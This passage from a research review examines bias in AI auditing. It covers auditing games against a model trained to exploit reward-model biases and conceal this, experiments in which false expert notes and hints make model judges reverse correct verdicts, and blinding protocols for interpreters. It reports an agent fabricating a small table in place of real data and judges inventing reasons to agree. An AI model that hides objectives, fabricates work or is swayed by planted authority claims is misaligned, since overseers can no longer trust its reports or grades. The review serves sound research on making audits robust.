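Haklay and colleagues propose a check that does not use human labels. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They use the size of the change as a distance between heads and calculate whether the members of each group are closer to one another than to other heads. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1. The published IOI groups for GPT-2 small scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The agent would have scored 0.21 if it had copied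 the published groups, so its lower score is further evidence that it was not simply reciting them. But the measure tests only the grouping, so a correct group would score well even if its description were false.

### An auditor that did not know the study

Prior knowledge helped Claude with published circuits, but it can mislead an agent during an audit. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged auditors to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with agents to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs).

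The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's answers during later training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds to users, taught the target to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to establish that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models, not just find the habits.

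Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the 2025 study. An auditor with that knowledge might have recognised the target from its first chocolate recipe. Sonnet 4.6 still had more general expectations, however, and one of these seems to have affected the results.

Some agents could search all of the target's training data, and others could search only the pretraining data. The agents limited to pretraining data did better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to the agents' strong prior that misalignment begins in post-training. Agents with all the data searched mainly the post-training data. Agents with only pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

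The prior was reasonable and partly correct, since post-training did teach the target to act on the biases. But the documents that explained the biases were in the pretraining data. Suppose an agent has time for 20 searches, and each search of the pretraining data has a 10% chance of finding the documents. Its chance of finding them is 88% if it makes all 20 searches there, but 19% if it makes only two there and spends the rest on post-training data.

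A prior can therefore affect which evidence an agent collects, as well as how it reads that evidence. The agent can correctly interpret every document it finds and still miss the cause, and a reviewer who checks only those documents will not discover the problem.

The researchers' explanation is consistent with where the agents searched, but they did not test it by changing the agents' expectations. The additional data may also have made the right documents harder to find. Limiting an agent to pretraining data also hints at where to look, even if unintentionally. A better test would give agents all the data and require some of them to split their searches equally between the two stages.

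Anthropic reports that agents with no training data won 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% without them, even with other interpretability tools. Both groups used the same auditor, so the auditor's prior knowledge cannot easily explain the difference. The grading is a possible weakness, because the researchers found an earlier rubric too strict and changed it to give more credit for evidence from the target's internals, the kind NLAs provide. They finalized the new rubric before grading all the runs.

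The NLA began as a copy of the target, so it had also learned about the Oxford study, although its later training data did not mention the study. When it described a chocolate recipe as a known reward-model bias, it might have been drawing on its own weights and not on the activation. The difference hardly matters for this audit, because the NLA's knowledge of the study came from the target, but it would matter to someone asking whether the target was thinking about reward models when it wrote the recipe. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which is some evidence that the activation contributed.

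### Blinded teams and repeated runs

In the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and his colleagues originally gave the challenge to four human teams that did not know the objective, and three found it. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The teams' success rate is not comparable with the agents' 12% to 15%, because success in the 2025 study depended heavily on access to training data.

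Blinding kept the answer from the teams but could not remove their general beliefs about where misalignment comes from. People also cannot repeat the challenge blind once they have learned the answer, whereas agents can start every run from the same state with no memory of earlier attempts. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that single agents solved the same challenge 13% of the time and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

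Pooling may have helped simply by providing more attempts. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, four runs would have a 43% chance of at least one success. The higher rate therefore does not show that agents became better at abandoning a wrong hypothesis. If the agents all start with the same mistaken prior, extra runs will help less than this calculation suggests. Anthropic also developed its agents on this challenge, so they may do worse on others.

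An agent's ignorance of a study may also be temporary, because once the study enters a new model's training data, every agent built on that model may know its findings. Asking the model what it remembers is a useful check, but a model can fail to recognise a study and still anticipate its findings, as Claude's guess about entity tracking shows.

One precaution is to test agents on many different targets, so that remembering one answer helps little. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate them. They found that agents sometimes failed to use a helpful tool, could not separate its useful output from noise, or did not turn good evidence into the right hypothesis.

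Extra evidence sometimes made the agent worse at finding a behaviour. In one condition, it could read summaries of test conversations with the target, many about high-stakes sabotage. With the summaries, it detected that a target deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. The summaries may have led the agent to expect a different kind of problem, or may have distracted it from asking its own questions.

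## Experiments that give a model judge a false hint

The summaries in AuditBench changed both what the agent read and what it might expect to find, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A cleaner design keeps the evidence the same and adds one misleading remark, as Dror and colleagues did when they gave fingerprint examiners their own old cases with a false story. Several experiments from 2026 do this with language models. Most of them test judges, which grade the work of other models and do not explain activations, so applying the results to interpreters is an inference.

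### False hints to interpreters

The closest direct test is the one in which Li and colleagues used a false suggestion to get LIT to say that New Zealand's currency was the shekel. For each question, they picked the false suggestion at random from the other possible answers and worded it either tentatively ("I think") or firmly ("must be"). In the printed examples, verbalizers rejected false suggestions more often for very familiar subjects, such as the United States, than for less familiar ones, such as Ukraine, so a strong prior can protect against a bad hint.

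Patchscopes lost less accuracy than LIT, but its accuracy had little room to fall. At the one layer Li and colleagues used for this test, it was right only 6% to 16% of the time without any hint. Harmless rewording also lowered LIT's average accuracy by about 4 percentage points, so part of the drop caused by the hints may come from the change in wording. Activation oracles are similarly sensitive, and Jo concludes that before treating a negative answer as informative, an auditor should check that asking the same question can recover something already known to be in the activations.

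Kim and colleagues saw hints work in the other direction, from explainers to the people checking their descriptions. One participant could not find a concept in a feature's examples and borrowed the explainers' phrase "careful examination of records", then looked again and found several examples that did not fit. Another read the descriptions before the examples and reversed three verdicts after a closer look. The study had no comparison group without the descriptions, so these are only anecdotes.

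No published experiment seems to have given a false hint to an explainer that reads text. A simple test would be to show an explainer the same snippets twice, once without a label and once with a false label attributed to an earlier explainer, and count how often the new description follows the false label. For now, the best evidence comes from experiments on model judges.

### One false note

The fullest experiment is in *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), where the judges could check the work they were grading. Each judge received a full record of an agent's attempt at a task, such as moving records into a database, fixing a software bug or answering a question from the web. The judge also had tools to query the database, run code, open files or search the web, depending on the task, and had to investigate before deciding whether the agent had succeeded. Automatic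 checks, independent of the judge, determined the correct verdict.

The tasks came from five datasets, with about 980 tasks for each of four judges. Each judge graded every task three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then graded it three more times with a note that contradicted this verdict. If the judge had passed the work, the note stated that a domain expert had already reviewed it and was confident that some requirements were unmet. If the judge had failed the work, the expert had supposedly found that it met them all. The main measure is

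harmful flip rate = correct verdicts that became wrong with the note ÷ all verdicts that were correct without it

The table's averages weight each dataset equally. The last column shows accuracy if the note appears only on tasks the judge would otherwise have graded correctly.

| Judge | Average harmful flip rate | Range across datasets | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with false notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
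| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40% | 36–48% | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 38% | 12–77% | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 27% | 6–48% | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 3–27% | 74.7% | 66.8% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it, so being good at grading did not make it harder to mislead. Some of the extreme figures may be unreliable. Qwen's 77% comes from only 47 verdicts, and Sonnet's 3% comes from SWE-bench Verified, where Sonnet was judging its own code and may have been reluctant to change its mind.

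Brown and colleagues suggest that judges may be harder to mislead when a task has a decisive test, as programming tasks often do. Their results only partly support this, since GPT-OSS reversed 36% of its correct verdicts on SWE-bench Verified, which has such tests, but 6% on questions about the web, which do not.

The harmful flip rate also includes changes that would happen if a judge repeated the task without the note. Suppose a judge grades a borderline case correctly 70% of the time. Even if the majority of its first three runs were correct, the majority of its next three would be wrong about 22% of the time.

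Ordinary inconsistency in the judges' verdicts cannot explain the whole effect, because a weaker note changed fewer verdicts. In that note, a reviewer who had "only skimmed" the record thought the agent might not have finished. Averaged over judges and datasets, the judges reversed 11% of their correct verdicts after the weaker note and 31% after the expert's. Inconsistency should affect both figures equally, so the 20-point difference very probably comes from what the notes said. It is less clear how much of the 11% the weaker note caused.

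On four of the five datasets, false hints led the judges to reverse a larger share of their correct passes than of their correct fails. In the database tasks, for example, they reversed 61% of correct passes and 34% of correct fails. SWE-bench Verified was the exception, with 21% of correct passes and 36% of correct fails reversed. Brown and colleagues suspect that it was harder to persuade a judge that the agent's code had failed because the code had passed tests.

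### What made the note persuasive

A pass or fail verdict is too coarse for comparing one wording with another. Brown and colleagues therefore gave Sonnet 4.6 records of failed tasks with a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and asked which of them had occurred. The notes named every error on the list. The researchers measured how many of the remaining errors the note led Sonnet to add:

effect = (errors marked with the note − errors marked without it) ÷ (errors on the list − errors marked without it)

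If Sonnet marked 2 of 12 errors without the note and 8 with it, the effect would be 60%.

| What the researchers varied | Effect of each version |
|---|---|
| Assertion | States that the errors occurred: 65.2%; asks the judge to check for them: 21.6% |
| Claimed source | Domain expert: 79.8%; reviewer: 68.5%; no source: 61.9%; automated checker: 53.5%; another model judge: 38.1% |
| Certainty | "Definitely": 62.4%; "likely": 40.9%; "appearing to": 35.3%; "possibly": 21.9% |
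| Placement | System prompt, which holds the judge's standing instructions: 77.2%; user message at the end: 65.6%; a turn within the agent's record: 43.2% |

A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of the same length, so Sonnet was responding to the claim and not just to the presence of a reviewer. Repeating the note in 25 places in the agent's record had no more effect than including it once.

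These percentages measure how much the note changed Sonnet's judgments, not how often Sonnet was wrong. The individual errors had no answer key, and since all the tasks had failed, some of the extra errors Sonnet reported may have been real. Brown and colleagues also ran this experiment on only one judge.

In an automated audit, the earlier opinion usually comes from another model. That source influenced Sonnet least, but Sonnet still added more than a third of the remaining errors. An activation oracle's guess could plausibly influence an auditing agent in the same way.

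### How the judges reached the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues compared each wrong verdict with the same judge's work on the same task without the note. They sorted the mistakes into three kinds.

In over-trust, the judge investigates properly and reaches the right conclusion, but gives the note's verdict anyway. In one case, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it confirmed the same thing but failed the work with 70% confidence, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

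In hallucination, the judge makes up a reason to agree with the hint. For example, one judge found that an agent had sorted all nine files correctly but failed the work anyway, falsely claiming that the files were in the wrong directory.

Under-investigation means that the judge stops checking as soon as it finds something that fits the note. One task was to analyse a company database with about 300,000 employees, but the agent made up a 12-row table and analysed that instead. Without the note, the judge counted the real records and scored the work 25 out of 100. A judge told that the work was complete looked only at the small table and scored the work 95.

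Three models sorted the mistakes by majority vote. Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's, while the two open models' mistakes were spread more evenly over the three kinds. Three people independently sorted 97 harmful flips without seeing the models' answers and found over-trust in 73% of them. The models had attributed flips to hallucination 26 times and the people only 9 times, so the published share of hallucination is probably too high. Both the people and the models relied on what the judge wrote, which may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

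Some of the cases counted as over-trust involve a new interpretation of the same fact, much like Green's changes to the Madrid fingerprint. An agent asked to list five East Asian string instruments in a museum called one a huqin. The museum calls it an erhu, which is one kind of huqin. Without the note, the judge accepted the broader name in two of three runs. With the note, it rejected the answer in all three, even though it still identified an erhu as a huqin. Feature labels often raise the same question of whether a broad name is good enough, and they rarely come with an automatic check.

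A judge with no reason to doubt an expert should give the expert's opinion some weight. Before it had the note, the judge in the database example put the odds of success at 99 to 1. To end up 70% confident of failure, it would have to treat the expert's opinion as multiplying the odds of failure by 231. An expert who is right 95% of the time, whether the work is good or bad, would multiply them by only 19, leaving the judge about 84% confident that the work had succeeded. Deferring made sense only if the expert was almost never wrong, and the note gave no evidence of that.

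The Claude judges reversed correct verdicts more often when they took more turns to investigate, with correlations of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet. The correlation was negative for the open models, at −0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen. The researchers did not control how long a judge investigated, so these figures do not show that longer investigations cause mistakes. Difficult tasks may take longer and also leave more room for doubt, or a judge may keep checking because its findings contradict the note. The correlations are also weak, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in the Claude judges' reversals.

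### When the note was right

Because the note always contradicted the judge's first verdict, it was true whenever that verdict was wrong. In the runs that Brown and colleagues used to test remedies, the note led Sonnet to correct 30% of its wrong verdicts and reverse 18% of its correct ones. In the main experiment, Opus corrected 150 of 232 wrong verdicts (65%) and reversed 287 of 747 correct ones (38%). Both judges were more likely to follow a true note than a false one. They may have weighed the note against the evidence, or they may have been less sure of their wrong verdicts from the start.

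Across the four judges, about a third of the corrections came from better investigation. In one case, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the page was blocked. The judge assumed the claim was true when it had no note, but when given the note it found an archived copy and saw that the film was not on the list. In another 38% of corrections, the judge reinterpreted evidence it already had, and in 29% it simply adopted the note's verdict.

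When the note contradicted every first verdict, right or wrong, Sonnet's overall accuracy hardly changed (74.7% to 75.1%), but Opus's fell from 76.3% to 62.3%. These results depend on how often the note is true. The judges were right about three times in four without it, so the note was false about three times in four. A competent human reviewer would be right much more often, and their notes could well make a judge more accurate, but the judge's verdict would still be poor confirmation of the reviewer's.

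### A judge's own earlier answers

Misleading context can come from a judge's own earlier answers as well as from a reviewer, because a judge that grades many items in one conversation has those answers in its prompt. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier answers affect the next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. They answered each question up to ten times on its own and up to ten times after a history of 5 to 50 similar questions with answers that were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly divided.

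The most common answer changed in 15.3% of the comparisons. On average, five earlier questions had as much effect as fifty. The average shift was about 14 percentage points when a model had been very uncertain without the history, and 4 points when it had always given the same answer. Human examiners are also easier to influence when the evidence is unclear.

Temkit concludes that models drift towards whichever answer is more common in the history, but its scores do not support this. The probability of "yes" rose after every kind of history, by about 11 points when the history was mostly "no", 10 when it was balanced, and 5 when it was mostly "yes". For example, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five rude or inflammatory comments every time it judged them alone, but accepted them every time after ten mostly negative answers. A rude comment may seem acceptable after a series of threats and hate speech.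 The experiment is still good evidence that a history can change a model's verdicts.

In another test, three models judged 21 items in a single conversation, in a fixed order from clearly good to borderline to clearly bad. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the beginning to 100% by the 14th position. Temkit describes this as dramatic drift, but an accurate judge would also have said "no" more often as the items got worse, a problem Temkit acknowledges in an appendix. A better test compares each answer with the model's answer to the same item on its own, and by that measure the fixed order had no significant overall effect.

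Temkit recommends mixing good and bad items because the steady rise disappeared when the models judged them in a mixed order, but it would have disappeared for an accurate judge too. In the mixed order, the models' answers differed more from the answers they gave when judging each item alone, with an average shift of about 12 points. An explainer that labels many features in one conversation might be open to similar effects, and mixing the features would not necessarily remove them.

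### Other agents' opinions

Sometimes a hint changes both the work and the judge's opinion of it. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, separated these two effects. A model answered a question, read the opinions of six invented people and answered again. Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once with the six opinions visible and once without. Since they rated the same answer both times, a consistent difference in the ratings had to come from the judges.

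The opinions changed the answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, an automatic classifier estimated the probability that each answer supported a chosen false claim. The average was 14.2% when the model had read no opinions, 32.6% when all six people supported the claim, and 9.0% when all six gave the correct answer.

The opinions also changed the ratings, but not in the same direction for every judge. On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B tended to rate an answer higher when it could see six correct opinions and lower when it could see six wrong ones. Gemma, Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen showed almost no difference. Guerra and colleagues point out that these results don't show which judges follow the opinions they see, because the analysis did not account for whether the answer agreed with those opinions. A judge that sees wrong opinions might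 rate an answer higher because the answer agrees with them and so seems more plausible, or because it disagrees with them and looks better by comparison.

The ratings were not very accurate to begin with. The four open models gave known correct answers an average of 3.91 and known wrong answers 2.32. When they also had the official answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. The models agreed only weakly with one another, even when they could not see the six opinions.

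Using several judges or interpreters therefore does not reliably cancel the effect of a hint, and it may hide the effect. If a hint raises one judge's rating by half a point and lowers another's by the same amount, the average stays the same, and an auditor who looks only at the average will not know that the hint affected either judge.

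## Hiding and staging information for a model interpreter

If the judge or interpreter never receives a hint, an auditor doesn't need to detect its effect. Leaving information out of a prompt is blinding in the forensic sense, and it is easier to do with a model than with a human colleague. But the hint is often already in the conversation or mixed with material the model needs. The obvious shortcut is to leave it there and tell the model to disregard it.

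### Telling a model to disregard information

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this shortcut on decisions about people. They used 65 scenarios with a yes-or-no question, such as whether to approve someone's loan, and made eight versions of each by varying the person's gender and race. A ninth version mentioned neither. The difference between a model's answer to the ninth version and its answers to the other eight measures how much the information about gender and race affected its answers.

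They measured answers in logits, here the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". If a model would otherwise give "yes" a probability of 50%, a shift of 1.34 logits towards "yes" raises that to 79%, and a shift of 5.46 raises it to 99.6%. The table gives the average distance from the blind answer.

| What the prompt added | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
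| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The question "What would your decision have been if you didn't know?" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A second version of the scenario, without race or gender | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every added instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The instructions did weaken some of the models' overall preferences for particular groups, so a reviewer who compared only group averages might have thought they worked. Part of the shift may come from the wording of the instructions, which often made the models more likely to say "yes" to anyone. Either way, asking a model what it would have decided without the information did not produce that decision.

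The last row is the most discouraging for anyone who hopes to remove information from a conversation partway through. The model received a redacted scenario, presented as its own rewriting, and was told to imagine that it had never seen the original. Differences between groups were no longer detectable, but individual answers were still far from the blind ones.

Consulting a fresh copy of the model worked better. Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool that sent a prompt to a new copy of itself with no access to the conversation. The models seldom used it on their own. GPT-4.1 did so in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35% when asked what it would have decided without knowing them. The models' redactions were also poor. Qwen left gendered pronouns in most of its calls, and both models sometimes left out the question, apparently as if the copy could read the earlier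 conversation. When the researchers did the redaction themselves and supplied the copy's answer, both models usually adopted it, and their final answers were closer to the blind ones than with any other method.

The exceptions tended to favour the user. In a second experiment, the models had to take sides in 60 disputes involving the user, such as one with a roommate about washing up. The fresh copy received both accounts, but with the parties identified only by letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the model was sometimes knowingly siding with the user. An auditor can avoid this problem by recording the blind copy's answer without passing it back to a model that has the biasing information.

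*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes an automated audit along these lines. One model, acting like a forensic case manager, rewrites a conversation to remove the user's opinions and identity. A fresh copy of the model under audit answers the rewritten version, and the audit compares that answer with the reply to the original. The rewriting model's instructions forbid turning an opinion into its opposite, since that would replace one hint with another.

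Newer models are better at holding back what they have read. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models play a character in short scenes, each containing a fact the character could not know, for example because other people had discussed it in a foreign language. To correct for guessing, Zhang paired each scene with a twin containing a different hidden fact, and subtracted the rate at which replies named the twin's fact. Eleven open models used facts from speech the character could not understand at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and facts from speech the character could not hear at 72 points above. Most of these models could correctly state what the character had perceived. Five of six proprietary models stayed at or below 9 points on the same tests.

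Their restraint sometimes depended on the layout and wording of the prompt. Changing these without changing the facts raised the figure from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A fact can also sway a model's judgment without the model stating it, which Zhang's test would not detect. Christian and Mazor's results may overstate the problem for current models, but an auditor would still be unwise to rely on an instruction.

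A program used records of what each character could perceive to remove the hidden facts before the model received the scene. This reduced open models' use of those facts from an average of 61 points to zero. When Zhang asked the models to do their own filtering, they also removed information the character was allowed to know. Their use of private messages the character could read fell by 41 points, compared with 3 points when the program did the filtering. An auditor who has one model redact evidence for another should expect similar losses.

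### What a warning gains and loses

The case for a simple instruction is stronger when its purpose is to make a judge suspicious of an opinion and not to make it forget one. Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the false expert's note from their main experiment:

- A one-line guard warned that any earlier review might be unreliable and told the judge to reach its own conclusion.
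- A checklist required the judge to work out the task's requirements and cite something it had observed for each.
- A "learned skill", a page of working habits drawn from the judge's past runs, told it to verify claims and take requirements literally.
- A second pass reviewed every "fail" verdict and overturned it if it did not cite a specific failure.

The first two columns of figures below are their results. The last two apply those rates to a hypothetical batch of 100 verdicts that the note contradicts. They show how the number of correct verdicts changes if the note is right in 25 cases, and if it is right in 50.

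| Remedy | Correct verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts corrected | Note right about 25 | Note right about 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −6.0 | +6.0 |
| Guard | 5% | 12% | −0.8 | +3.5 |
| Checklist | 16% | 19% | −7.3 | +1.5 |
| Learned skill | 8% | 13% | −2.8 | +2.5 |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% | −4.8 | +6.5 |

The guard is the best of the four when the note is usually wrong, and it takes almost no extra effort. When the note is right half the time, a judge with no guard does better, because the guard also discourages useful corrections. The checklist does worse than no remedy in both cases. Auditors could choose between these remedies if they knew how reliable the earlier opinions were, but they seldom know that in advance.

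These results are probably optimistic. Brown and colleagues wrote the guard and the learned skill knowing that the threat would be an earlier verdict from an authority, and they tested only one judge. They argue against blinding judges to context altogether. They think a judge should consider an earlier opinion but accept it only when its own investigation confirms it.

Staging is a way to pursue that aim without trusting the judge to manage it. A judge could investigate and record a verdict before receiving the note, then use the note to reach a second verdict. This would keep the first verdict independent of the note while still allowing the note to improve the second. None of the four remedies delayed the note, so it is unclear how many of the helpful corrections staging would preserve.

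### Replacing names with codes

Some of the most suggestive information in a prompt is a name. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, noticed this while building a system in which Claude ranked genes as possible targets for cancer drugs. Claude was supposed to rank them from a table of measurements, but it had also read about the famous ones. The remedy has six steps:

1. Find the columns containing names that the model may know.
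2. Replace each name with a code, such as Gene_088, and use the same code in every table.
3. Look for measurements that could give the name away, then rescale them, group them into ranges or drop them.
4. Shuffle the rows.
5. Give the coded version and the named version to the same model in separate fresh sessions.
6. Compare the two answers and turn the codes back into names.

Cuccarese tried this on four cancers, asking Claude to choose the best 20 of 100 genes for each. Hiding the gene names changed an average of 16% of the list, or about three of the 20 genes. In colorectal cancer, Claude ranked the well-known gene KRAS 1st by name and 5th by code. When given the name, it cited "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", although the table didn't mention such drugs. In glioblastoma, a brain cancer, PTEN ranked 3rd by name and 15th by code. The more obscure DPP8 had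 the strongest signal of its kind in that table, but it fell from 3rd to 9th when Claude was given its name.

Claude's knowledge of KRAS is accurate, and someone choosing a drug target might want it included. Both versions found the same number of targets that already have approved drugs. Cuccarese claims only that comparing the two versions shows how much of a ranking came from the table, not that the coded rankings are better.

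A code hides a name only if the rest of the data doesn't reveal it. Cuccarese points out that a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS. Claude may therefore have recognised Gene_088, in which case the comparison understates the effect of the name.

The test is small, with a single author, one model and one run of each version per cancer. Two runs of the same version would probably also produce different lists, so an unknown part of the 16% is ordinary variation. A companion test on about 500 large American companies gives better evidence that names matter. Over five repetitions, revealing the companies' stock symbols changed an average of seven of the top 20 investments, and the same two companies moved up the ranking in four of the five.

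Coded labels would be easy to use with the research agents that study circuits. Claude could recite the functions of GPT-2's attention heads by number, so replacing "9.9" with an arbitrary code would remove one way to recall the answer. But the example sentence, in which John gives Mary a drink, would still identify the task, just as the mutation rate identifies KRAS.

An auditor can hide less from the interpreter in feature labelling, because the words in the snippets are what the feature responds to, and masking them destroys the evidence. The auditor can still mask details that accompany the snippets, such as the target's name, the layer and the feature's number.

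### Reading the activation before the question arrives

With verbalizers, the suggestive information is often the question itself. In the two-step method of Zhao and colleagues, an inverter reads the activation and writes a reconstructed text, using the same instruction every time. A second model then answers the question from that text, and only this model receives the question.

The arrangement resembles linear sequential unmasking, in which a fingerprint examiner records what a latent print shows before looking at the suspect's. Zhao and colleagues do not draw this comparison; they present the method as a remedy for invented details. Both procedures produce a written record before introducing the suggestive information. For example, if the inverter writes only that an awards ceremony took place and the final answer names Carl Reiner as the host, the name must have come from the answering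 model.

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with three verbalizers trained to answer questions directly. They used activations from 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' medical notes. The last column gives the results for an answering model that received no text.

| | Three direct verbalizers | Two-step method | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented a patient's name | 87–99% | 10% | 0% |
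| Gave the correct name | 1–9% | 3% | 0% |
| Gave the age to within two years | 32–39% | 27% | 20% |
| Gave the correct sex | 99–100% | 70% | 70% |

The two-step method invents few names largely because it gives few names at all. It did no better at identifying the patient's sex than a model given nothing to read. The direct verbalizers were nearly always right about the patient's sex, so the activations did contain this information and the inverter failed to pass it on. The two-step method was better at broader content. On a set of harmful requests, it scored 0.77 out of 1 for identifying what the user wanted, compared with 0.54 to 0.66 for the others.

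Part of the loss came from later training. With an earlier version of the inverter, trained only to reproduce text, answers gave the correct sex 96% of the time and the correct age 49% of the time. The rewards that Zhao and colleagues added later improved performance on most kinds of text but worsened it on these two facts. Those rewards cannot explain the low rate of invented names, which was already only 6% with the earlier version. The low rate may come from hiding the question or from training on reconstruction. Direct verbalizers differ from the inverter in both respects, so comparing them cannot separate the two explanations.

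An inverter that isn't given the question has no basis for choosing which details to report. A fingerprint examiner has the same difficulty with a latent print, which is one reason LSU allows some additions after the first analysis. An auditor could similarly give a fresh verbalizer both the activation and the question, and keep its answer separate from the first reading. The auditor would then know that anything new in the second answer appeared only after the question was supplied.

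Hiding the question also does not prevent errors that come from the inverter's own expectations. The inverter that turned Pizza Hut Park into the Emirates Stadium was not given a question.

### A protocol for labelling one feature

The following protocol applies LSU-E, which orders information by biasing power, objectivity and relevance, to a language model that labels an SAE feature. The protocol is an illustration devised for this report, and nobody has tested it.

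Suppose auditors suspect that a customer-service model hides refunds from customers who are entitled to them. One of the model's features activates on phrases such as "unfortunately we are unable to" and "I'm afraid that isn't possible". An earlier explainer, which had been given the auditors' suspicion, labelled the feature "concealing refunds". The auditors want to know whether the explainer based the label on the feature or on the suspicion.

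A short program acts as case manager. It holds the whole file, removes information the interpreter should not see, and releases the rest in stages.

| Information | Release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Active snippets, from weak to strong, with their activations | Stage 1 | They are the main evidence |
| Inactive snippets that closely resemble the active ones | Stage 1 | They separate narrow labels from broad ones |
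| Words the feature makes the target more likely to write | Stage 2 | They come from the target but can distract an explainer |
| The suspected behaviour | Stage 3 | It strongly suggests an answer |
| The earlier label | Never | It is an opinion about the same evidence |
| The target's name, the layer and the feature's number | Never | They could prompt a remembered finding |

Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could set cut-off ratings and withhold any information rated above them from the examiner. They leave the values open because cases differ so much. Here, the interpreter never receives the information in the last two rows. The program can compare the new labels with the earlier one at the end, so no interpreter needs to read the earlier label.

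At each stage, the program starts five new copies of the interpreter. Every copy receives all the information released so far, with the snippets in a different random order, but no other copy's label. It records five things:

- its best description of the feature
- the closest alternative
- the odds it gives between the two
- any snippets that fit neither
- a new text on which the two descriptions predict different activity

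The program saves these records and the full prompt before it releases anything else. *Decision-making at the crime scene* recommends that human investigators keep systematic records of the information they receive before and during an examination. For a model, the saved prompt is a complete record of that information.

Each stage needs a fresh context because an interpreter that has read the suspicion cannot return to judging without it. Christian and Mazor's redacted scenarios failed for this reason, even when the model was told to consider nothing else. A judge's earlier answers can also shift its later ones, so a copy that had written "polite refusals" might defend that label or overreact against it. Unlike a human examiner, a model can be reset and copied, so auditors can compare interpreters that differ only in what they have been told.

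In a hypothetical case, all five copies label the feature "polite refusals" at stage 1 and again at stage 2, where the promoted words include "sorry" and "unable". At stage 3, four of the five label it "concealing refunds". Stage 3 added the suspicion but no evidence about the feature, so the suspicion probably caused the change. If the suspicion had no effect, the four "concealing refunds" labels would all fall in stage 3 only about one time in 270.

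The new label could still be correct. The suspicion may have drawn attention to something that the first ten copies missed, and the auditors can check by running new texts through the target. A polite, truthful refusal would activate the feature if it represents polite refusals, while a blunt lie about refunds, with no apology, would activate it if it represents concealment. The auditors can use the suspicion as a source of hypotheses without counting it as evidence.

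The final report should therefore give the labels from all three stages side by side. In the gunshot experiment, pathologists who examined the autopsy photographs first still changed their conclusions to fit the background information. Dror and colleagues suggest that the order makes little difference when the physical evidence is very weak or very clear. The same may be true of features. When snippets fit almost any description, a label from stage 1 may reflect little besides the interpreter's prior.

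Quigley-McBride and colleagues also want examiners to document and justify any change they make after seeing new information, such as the ranking from a database search. A written justification is weaker protection when the interpreter is a model, because some of Brown and colleagues' judges made up reasons to agree with the note. The program can at least check that the snippets the interpreter quotes exist and that the feature was active where the interpreter says it was.

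The protocol uses 15 calls to the interpreter where the usual method uses one. At the 2025 price of about $200 per million features, it would cost roughly $3,000 per million, and somewhat more with the longer prompts. Deciding what to withhold is likely to be harder. For example, the list of promoted words distracted EleutherAI's explainers on average but led them to the right answer for the feature behind "her" and "herself". Similarly, telling the interpreter that the target is a customer-service model gives it a better idea of which features to expect, but this changes its prior without adding to the evidence in the snippets. The target's purpose therefore belongs in a late stage, with its effect on the label recorded.

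### Knowledge that remains in the weights

All 15 copies have the same weights, so they share whatever expectations training gave them. No stage of the protocol can remove those expectations, and instructing the copies to set them aside is unlikely to help much.

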